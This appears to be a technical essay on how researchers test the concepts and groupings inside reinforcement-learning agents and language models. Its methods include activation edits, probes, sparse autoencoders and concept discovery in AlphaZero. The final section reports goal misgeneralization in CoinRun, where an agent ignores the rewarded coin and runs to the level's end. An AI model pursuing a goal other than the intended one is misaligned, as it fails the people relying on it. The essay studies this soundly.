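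An edit can mislead if it pushes activations outside their normal range. Suppose the toy network also subtracted c − 3 from the score for "right" whenever c was above 3. In the corridor c is always 0 or 1, so this would never matter. But if a researcher set c to 5, the score on square 2 would fall from 1 to −1 and the agent would step left, which would look like proof that it uses colour. Setting c only to values it normally takes avoids this mistake.

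Erasing a feature removes its direction u from h. If u has length 1, the result is h′ = h − (u · h)u, which has no component along u for a probe to read. But setting a feature to zero can supply false information. In the toy network, for example, w = 0 means "no end wall". Researchers often substitute the feature's average value instead, which here is 0.25. The score for "right" is then 0.5 everywhere, and the agent makes a mistake only on square 5. An agent can therefore depend heavily on a feature and still act the same in three-quarters of situations without it.

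Editing a feature can have no effect even when the agent uses that feature, because the network may hold a copy that the edit missed. Suppose two activations both detect the end wall, and the network uses whichever is larger. Erasing either one alone changes nothing, but erasing both makes the agent on square 5 walk into the wall. GPT-OSS-20B may have had such backups in the grid world, where replacing activations at a single layer never changed its action but replacing them at all layers did.

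A swap copies activations from one situation into another. Each copied value comes from a real run, so it is within its normal range, but its combination with the other activations may be new to the network. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took the memory of a recurrent agent that had already settled on a solution and copied it into the start of a new episode. This reduced the most common time to settle from about 250 steps to about 50. Randomising the parts of the memory that ranked highest in a correlation analysis brought the time back to 250. Since the agents did no worse than without a transplant, the randomising probably removed useful information without doing much other damage.

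### Swaps within and across groups

Swapping activations between two situations can also test how finely an agent distinguishes situations. If the agent puts both in the same group, swapping the activations that encode the group should change nothing. If it puts them in different groups that call for different actions, the swap should change what it does.

In the ten-state example, R is the best action in both s1 and s4. L gives no reward in either state, but R gives a reward of 2 in s1 and 5 in s4. The policy-preserving partition can merge the two states, but the a\*-preserving partition can't. If a network computes the action-values and a researcher copies the activations that encode them from s4 into s1, the agent still presses R, but its score for R rises from 2 to 5. The change in score shows that the network distinguishes the two states, although the swap would seem to stay within a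 group if the researcher checked only the action.

A further edit can make this difference visible in behaviour. If researchers add 3 to the score for L, the agent in s1 switches to L, because 3 is more than 2. With the activations from s4 swapped in, it keeps pressing R, because 5 is more than 3. If researchers swap activations and record only the chosen action, they can't detect any distinction finer than the policy-preserving groups. To detect finer distinctions, they have to measure something that depends on them, such as the scores, a value estimate or the agent's later moves.

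The test is informative only if the researcher copies only the part of the activations that supposedly encodes the group. If they copy a whole layer and no connections bypass it, the network computes what it would have computed in the other state. Copying the layer's activations from s5 into s1 would then change R to L in any network that plays perfectly, however it groups the states.

### The maze network

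The 2023 maze experiment by Mini and colleagues was a partial swap of this kind. It replaced the eleven channels (grids of activations) that track the cheese with the same channels from another maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, which makes this a swap within a group, the action changed in 11% of cases. When the cheese was in a different place, the action changed in 40%. The 11% could be due to other information in the channels, or to combining eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another, which never normally happens in the network.

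We also shouldn't expect the 40% to be close to 100%, because moving the cheese doesn't change the best direction at every junction, and this agent sometimes ignores the cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, and the agent often heads there even when the cheese is somewhere else. A fairer ceiling would be how often moving the real cheese changes the agent's action.

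The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, a value they chose by trial on one maze. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over many targets, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to each step on the direct path to the target. On 13-by-13 mazes, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

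Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than either edit. The network must therefore also carry the cheese's location through other pathways, and an experiment that only erased these eleven channels would probably have underestimated how much the agent relies on that location. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid covering a 25-by-25 maze, so one activation covers about 1.6 squares in each direction. The edit worked at roughly that resolution, which is much finer than the choice between four moves.

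### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that learned to play without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 activations for every square. It updates this memory in three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

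The researchers guessed that a plan might consist of two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could assign the labels only after an episode had ended. They trained linear probes of two sizes. The smaller uses the 32 activations at a single square and has 160 weights, while the larger uses the activations in a 3-by-3 patch and has 1,440. Baseline probes used the same squares of the board itself instead of the activations. The scores below are F1 averaged over the five labels, so the very common label "never" doesn't dominate. The ranges cover the three layers.

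| Probe's input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Board in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares roughly doubled the baseline scores but added little to the scores from activations, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square's own position in memory. The baselines are easy to beat, since a linear probe that sees nine squares can't compute a route across the board. But the gap between the baseline and activation scores does show that the network has done much of that computation by the time the probe reads its activations.

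Bush and colleagues tested granularity with two other sets of labels. The first simplified the concepts to yes or no, so the probe had to predict only whether the agent would step onto a square again or push a box off it. Scores rose only slightly, though they should have risen much more if the network encoded the route without its directions. The second set labeled which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. Probes with 10,240 weights, which took a whole layer as input, did only a little better than their baseline. The plan seems to record what will happen at each square rather than which move the agent will make at each step.

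The decoded plan also improves as the network computes. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. The planned routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocked a corridor with another box and target at the far end. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed to wait 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps to solve at least half the levels. This fits the idea that the plan has to spread back from the end of the corridor before the agent makes its first push.

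### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, its direction for the appropriate move. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box, and repeated each test with random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

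| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, five sets of random directions succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route can evidently be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest evidence that the agent uses the probed features comes from the box's route at layer 3, where the probe's directions worked four times out of five and random edits almost never worked.

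Success fell when the edits were too weak or too strong. The researchers attribute the drop with strong edits to activations leaving their normal range. Editing extra squares along the long route increased success when the edits were weak but reduced it when they were strong.

An edit that only damages the network is unlikely to make the agent play better, so Bush and colleagues tried 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without time to wait. When they added the direction for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearby box out of the way, the agent solved levels it had otherwise failed. The result depended on the layer. At layer 2, the first edit worked well, but the second did no better than random. Had they tested only the second edit at that layer, they might have concluded that the agent doesn't use its plans for boxes.

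### Channels that hold the path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained DRC and found they could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square, and many mark a direction on their own. A "box right" channel, for example, is highly active on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Twenty channels follow boxes, ten follow the agent and 29 combine several directions, making 59 path channels in total.

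Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network can therefore store two plans for one square if boxes will cross it in different directions at different times. Bush and colleagues' labels record only the next push, so their probes would miss this distinction.

Taufeeque and colleagues then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and let the network recompute them from its other inputs. This keeps the activations closer to their normal range than holding them at zero. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

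They also wrote new moves directly into the channels and compared the results with edits based on probes:

| Channels edited | Edit changed the move as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7 ± 0.7 |
| Next-move channels, just before the output | 98.9 ± 0.4 and 99.7 ± 0.2 |

They conclude that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's own movement support this well, but for boxes the two ranges overlap, so the probe's direction was nearly as effective as the channels. The agent channels scored lower than the box channels because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations.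 The high scores in the last row are weak evidence of how the network groups situations, since almost any network will change its move if someone rewrites the move just before the output.

Each layer of the same network has two kinds of memory, a hidden state and a cell state, which look very similar, but the agent relies much more on the hidden state. When the hidden state carried over from the previous step was replaced with its average, the agent solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state reduced the solve rate by only 21%.

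### How the plan grows

A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a plan one square at a time. For example, if a box stands on square 2 of a row and its target is square 5, the agent has to push it right from squares 2, 3 and 4. The board image activates the "box right" channel at square 2, next to where the agent starts pushing, and at square 4, beside the target. One kernel spreads this activation right and another spreads it left. Activation from both sides reaches square 3, which completes the route.

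The kernels that pass activation from one direction's channel to another's are weaker, so routes turn mainly when they can't go straight on. Walls contribute negative values, and the extension kernels carry these back along the route until the activation of a dead-end route fades. If two directions compete for the same square, their near-term channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between "box down" and "box right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

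They tested the fading of dead ends by turning negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. In one level, the resulting plan ran through a wall. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which helps explain their lower figure.

The kernels encode part of the game's dynamics, namely which square each move leads to. As expected from the discussion of general agents, this knowledge is in the weights, so a researcher who probed only the activations could miss it.

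The activations in the path channels also don't record a route's length, even though each step slightly reduces the agent's reward. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. In ordinary play, shorter routes tend to connect first, so the agent usually picks the shorter one without comparing lengths.

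### Directions on squares, not kinds of board

These experiments show that the agent's plan is made of directions at individual squares. The studies found no need for a single label for the whole board, such as "box trapped" or "nearly solved". Two boards that differ only in one box's route can have the same plan everywhere else. This makes the plan much finer than the next move, which takes at most 2.3 bits to specify when there are five possible actions. But it's coarser than a full description of the board, because walls far from any route needn't affect it.

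Swapping the path channels between two boards could test both claims. If the boards have the same routes and differ only in distant walls, the swap should change nothing. If they have the same next move but different routes later on, the swap should change only the later moves. The researcher would have to repeat the swap at every step, because the network keeps revising its plan to fit the board it receives as input.

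The layout of the network probably encourages this granularity. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the work by Bush and colleagues, suggests that a memory shaped like the board makes it natural to learn a plan one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks, but all of them had the same design. A network without such a memory might group the same boards differently.

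Much of the network also remains unexplained. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They don't know how the agent decides to leave one box halfway, move another and then return to the first, which it sometimes does to save distance. Slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square can also switch it to a different plan for reasons that the best solution doesn't explain. The agent may therefore sometimes distinguish situations that its goal would let it treat the same way, and the path channels show the resulting plans but not why they differ.

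### Overriding a group in Prism

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) edited whole groups of activations instead of directions. He took a network trained to play Go on a 7-by-7 board and sorted its activations into 64 clusters. He then trained a new policy whose only input was the cluster number. In 500 board positions, he replaced that number with each of five alternatives, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. At the median position, 80% of the replacements changed the move.

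Pravetz concludes that the clusters drive the agent's behaviour. This is almost guaranteed for the new policy, because the cluster number is its only information about the board. The result doesn't show that the original network used these clusters. Changing the number left the move the same in 30.6% of trials. Some of those positions may have had few legal moves, but the figure also suggests that many clusters share a move, and that the 64 groups are therefore finer than the new policy needs.

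Winning doesn't require much detail here either. The new policy beat GnuGo, a standard Go program, in about 99% of games, as often as the original network did. But another network in the study put every position it met into one cluster, and its policy still won 98% of games with a single fixed strategy. GnuGo is evidently easy to exploit on such a small board, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the clusters preserve what a good player needs to know.

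Pravetz also made the policy play random legal moves whenever the position fell in a particular cluster. For the most common cluster, which covered 33.0% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 90.6%. For another, which covered 15.4%, it fell to 51.8%. So how often a cluster occurs is a poor guide to how much the win rate depends on good play there. This test shows where good moves matter, but not whether the agent needs to tell two clusters apart. To test that, one would have to merge the two clusters and see whether the agent plays worse.

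The cluster boundaries are not very stable. Clustering the same activations again from different random starting points gave groupings with an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Swapping activations in the original network would be a better test of whether it uses any of these groupings. A cluster is too coarse if exchanging the activations of two positions in it changes the original network's move.

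In the video game Breakout, the clusters were clearly too coarse. The original agent scored 15.1 points per life, but a policy that received only the cluster number scored 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on how the ball is moving, and the clusters grouped frames that look alike but need opposite moves. The original agent had played well using these activations, so the clustering probably lost this distinction, not the network.

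## Finding features without naming them first

Because supervised probes need labels, the map probes for GPT-OSS-20B couldn't help explain why the agent went out of its way to collect a useless key. Human labels also limit what researchers can learn from an agent that plays better than people do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Such probes can't reveal concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The study also broke the activations into recurring components without using labels, and people could interpret several of these components.

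### Combining simple labels

A partial solution is to write simple labels and let a program search for combinations. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for individual nodes in agents that play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They wrote yes-or-no concepts such as "the player's total is 17" and checked them in 10,000 states. The program then searched for formulas that joined up to five concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A node counts as active if its activation is above zero, and its match with a formula is

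J = (states where both hold) / (states where at least one holds).

In the Blackjack agent, one node matched "the total is 17 to 21" with J = 0.92. Its outgoing weights favour stopping over taking another card, as good players usually do with such totals. The node seems to group totals by best action, but the cutoff at zero may have created this grouping. If the activation rises steadily with the player's total and happens to cross zero at 17, the node encodes the total much more finely than the formula does.

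High scores can also be easy to get. Another node matched "the total is not 9, 10 or 11" with J = 0.89, but a node that was always active would also match that formula well, because most hands have some other total. When Jiang and colleagues checked their formulas by lowering the player's total from 20 to 14, the 17-to-21 node switched off and the agent took a card. Any competent player would do the same, so this doesn't show that the node caused the choice. To test that, they would have had to change the node's activation while keeping the cards the same.

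### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large set of features, called a dictionary, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent, which leaves open whether it matches anything the agent uses. The standard version, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, works like this:

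1. Run the agent on many inputs and save one layer's activations, h.
2. An encoder computes a strength for each latent, f = max(0, Wh + b), where W and b are learned.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b′, where dᵢ is the learned direction of latent i, usually with length 1.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).
5. Researchers look at the inputs on which each latent is strongest and try to name what those inputs have in common.

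The first part of the loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activations. The second part penalizes the latents' strengths, which keeps most latents at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

In the toy network for the five-square corridor, the activation w represents an end wall on the right and c represents red walls. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the dictionary has two latents, "end wall" with direction (1, 0) and "red" with direction (0, 1). On square 5 between red walls, h = (1, 1). Both latents have strength 1 and rebuild the activations exactly, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Using the end-wall latent alone would halve the penalty to 0.1 but give (1, 0), and the error of 1 would raise the loss to 1.1.

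A third latent, "end wall and red", with direction (0.71, 0.71), can rebuild (1, 1) by itself at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the loss to 0.14. An encoder can produce this by setting the three strengths to max(0, w − c), max(0, c − w) and 1.41 × max(0, w + c − 1). The original "end wall" latent is now active only between blue walls.

Giving the dictionary a third latent made it distinguish end walls in red corridors from end walls in blue ones. The network hasn't changed, and its output still doesn't depend on colour, so someone reading the dictionary could wrongly conclude that the agent has separate categories for the two.

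### Larger dictionaries, narrower features

The same thing happens with dictionaries for language models, where it is called feature splitting. Several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. For example, Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but is no longer active on some cases that have their own latents. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of different sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding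 female-words latent was no longer active on it. The end-wall latent in the corridor developed the same kind of gap.

Latents can also merge independent properties. If a dictionary keeps colour and shape separate, it needs only six latents for three colours and three shapes, and two are active for each object. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one is active for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the merged latents even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

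Leask and colleagues tested how much information a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also used two existing dictionaries for a larger model. They then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that helped the smaller dictionary rebuild the activations supplied missing information, while one that made the reconstruction worse repeated information the dictionary already covered. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly divided up information that the smaller dictionary already had.

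They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German things and words starting with E, among others. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, but many latents that look like single features still seem to be combinations.

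Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They're unsure whether such a list exists at all. Counting latents therefore doesn't show how finely an agent groups situations, since training a larger dictionary can raise the count.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues propose a remedy called the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and reconstructs the activations several times, first from the first m₁ latents, then from the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the total error, Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², where h is the original activation vector and ĥₘ is its reconstruction from the first m latents.

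This penalizes gaps heavily. In the corridor example, suppose the first two latents must also rebuild the activations without the third. If both are inactive on square 5 between red walls, they produce (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), an error of 2. The combined latent saved only 0.06, so switching the end-wall latent off there no longer helps.

In an artificial dataset where the true features formed a tree, the nested sparse autoencoder recovered both broad and narrow features, while an ordinary one left gaps in the broad features. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, nesting reduced absorption and merging but rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that absorption and merging became much smaller problems but didn't disappear.

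Nesting also doesn't show which level of detail the agent uses. A nested dictionary might have a punctuation latent among its first hundred latents and a comma latent among its first thousand, even if the model's later layers treated all punctuation alike.

### An agent that has to guess the rule

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent playing the Game of Hidden Rules. The board holds nine objects that differ in shape, colour, size and position. At each step the agent puts one object into one of four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects the move. One of two hidden rules applies. Each rule assigns every shape to a bucket, and no shape has the same bucket under both. For example, circles go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other.

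To play well, the agent needs to track shape and which rule is in force, but not colour or size. The rule can't be determined before the first move, so the agent's best strategy is to guess, then switch if the game rejects the guess. The trained agent, a small transformer, did this in the episodes shown.

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves. For each shape and bucket, they collected the latents for which the agent was choosing that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time when the latent was active. They then treated each collection as a single detector that is active if any of its latents is.

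| Choice | Share of cases detected (%) | Share of detections that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object | 78.5 | 72.2 |
| Bucket | 100.0 | 51.3 |

The second column can fall below 80% because the latents in a collection often agree when they're right but make different mistakes. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, a detector that was always active would score 100% and 25%, so the bucket result is less impressive than its perfect detection rate suggests.

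These scores can't show whether the agent's features follow the hidden rule or just what is visible on the board, because Tan and colleagues didn't score colour or size. (Position wouldn't be a fair test, since the agent picks an object by giving its coordinates.) They also added a loss term that trains the latents to predict the agent's move, which favours features related to the move even if the activations contain many unrelated ones too. Training the autoencoder without that term and scoring colour in the same way would answer the question directly.

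Some individual latents were more informative. One was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which always succeeded. Each move fits only one of the rules, so each latent reflects which rule the agent is following, but only for one shape.

The agent may have no general feature for the rule, or the dictionary may have split that feature by shape. The dictionary had at least 8,720 latents for 256 activations, so it had plenty of room to do so. A nested dictionary would help, because a general feature for the rule should appear among its early latents.

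### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Separate dictionaries would make it hard to compare an agent before and after training. Latent 500 in one would not correspond to latent 500 in the other, and a feature might seem to split during training only because the second dictionary divided it differently.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training a single dictionary on activations pooled from the original model and its later versions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve maths problems and saved a version every 50 steps. The reward required a correct answer in a set format. They then measured how much each latent's average strength changed between the first version and the last.

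Only about ten of the 12,288 latents changed substantially. The largest change near the output was more than four times the largest change in an early layer. The latents that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problems, and to connecting phrases.

Du and colleagues tested whether these changes mattered by adding the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model's activations. The table gives percentages of problems.

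| Model | Correct and in the set format | Correct in any format | Used the set format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with added directions | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Adding the directions reproduced the effect of training, which at this stage was mostly a change of format. According to the paper's summary, the directions recovered about 80% of the gain, though in these figures the edited model scores slightly higher than the trained one. The differences in the middle column are small enough to be due to chance. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy in any format did rise, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

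A separate set of latents seemed to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting latents changed it by less than one percentage point. Adding the arithmetic latents to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training.

In this case, training mostly changed the strength of distinctions the model already made, and it strengthened ones that the reward depended on. The evidence that training created no new distinctions is weaker. The dictionary left about half the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new distinction could be in that half. It was also trained on the last token of each prompt, while Du and colleagues named the latents from tokens in the model's answers. In their summary, they mention a benchmark with artificial new features that could have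 tested this, but they report no results from it.

The exact features found in the study also depended on the kind of sparse autoencoder used. Du and colleagues trained five kinds on the same activations and compared the latents that the model's training had strengthened most. Between the kinds that kept few latents active, the closest matches had a similarity of about 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score 0.05. All five kinds showed the same broad pattern, in which formatting features grew stronger and content features grew weaker.

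### New concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for features using the agent's own choices. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers assumed that something in its activations distinguishes the continuation it prefers from those it rejects. For each position they looked for a vector v with

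v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected continuations. Of all the vectors that satisfy this, they wanted the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. (As printed, the condition also allows a vector made up entirely of zeros, so the working version presumably requires a positive difference.)

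Suppose a layer has two activations. Along the preferred continuation they are (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and along the rejected one they are (1, 1) and then (2, 2). Only the first activation differs between the continuations, so only the first entry of v needs to be nonzero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, tested a similar procedure on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concepts were about which pieces were on the board, but for only about 76% when they were more complex concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

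The search produced many vectors, some of which applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in several ways:

- They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.
- They tested whether a concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions that illustrate the concept, trained on some of those positions and then tried others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
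- They kept a concept only if directions found in AlphaZero's games described it better than directions found in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass the last two filters. The teaching test is especially useful for studying granularity. Students trained on some of a concept's positions improved more on that concept's other positions than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That suggests the concept's positions share something that matters for choosing moves, even if no one can say what it is.

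Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
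| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. But no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so some of the gain may come from learning to expect unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

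Because the method starts with AlphaZero's preferences, it finds features related to choosing moves but not any irrelevant details that AlphaZero keeps. It also leaves the boundaries of a concept unclear. One concept covered both a bishop move that provokes a weakness near the enemy king and a queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers admit it's hard to say exactly what the two moves share. AlphaZero may group such positions in a way that people don't, or the vector may combine several features.

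### The agent's distinctions or the dictionary's

One check is to train several dictionaries and keep only the features that appear in all of them. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritise such consistency. This check would remove accidents of a single training run, but not errors that every dictionary shares. In the corridor, the same penalty would favour learning "end wall and red" in any dictionary with a spare latent, so the feature could appear every time even though the agent ignores colour.

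Researchers could learn more by comparing two copies of a network, one trained with colour affecting the reward and one without. They could show both copies the same situations and train a single dictionary on the pooled activations, as Du and colleagues did. Any bias in the dictionary would apply to both copies, so if latents that differ only in colour became stronger in the first copy and weaker in the second, the difference would have to come from the agents.

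The most direct test is to exchange two narrow latents and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. On square 5 between red walls, we could switch off the latent for "end wall and red" and switch on the one for "end wall and blue", which changes the activations from (1, 1) to (1, 0). In the toy network, the score for "right" is −1 before and after the exchange, so the agent steps left both times and doesn't use the distinction that the dictionary makes. If colour has a weight of 3, the same exchange lowers the score from 2 to −1 and the agent steps left instead of right, which shows that it does use the distinction.

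This test applies only to distinctions the dictionary captures. Two situations can have identical latents and still differ in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't rebuild, h − ĥ. Swapping that remainder between the two situations would show whether the agent uses anything in it to tell them apart.

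## What behaviour in new situations reveals about an agent's groupings

Two ways of grouping situations can fit the same training equally well. In the five-square corridor, the cheese is always on square 4 during training, so an agent that can see it could learn to walk towards the cheese or to walk towards square 4. The first rule groups states by which side the cheese is on, the second by the agent's square, and both give the same steps in every training run. If a researcher moves the cheese to square 2 and starts the agent on square 3, the first rule leads left and the second leads right. The icy maze that exposed policy confounding worked the same way.

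Tests like this don't require access to activations. They can detect only distinctions that affect what the agent does.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind using CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

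The share of coins collected can hide this, because the agent often runs into the coin on its way. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue coins anywhere. So this kind of network can learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level when its reward depends on the difference.

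"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the end wall. To separate these, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases. Yet its critic gave its highest value estimates just before the wall. In 950 images from different stages of levels, a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's average estimates.

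The actor and critic shared most of their layers, so they computed their outputs from the same activations, but one output depended on the wall and the other apparently didn't. Watching the agent play shows only how the actor groups situations.

### What the agent's choice leaves open

An agent that runs past the coin may not register it at all, or its activations may encode the coin while its policy ignores it. Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent of the second kind, which often ignores the cheese even though its activations track it. To find out which is true in CoinRun, one could freeze the shared layers and retrain only the output on randomly placed coins, as Hüyük and colleagues did with grey mazes. If the agent then learned to collect coins, its activations must already have encoded where they were.

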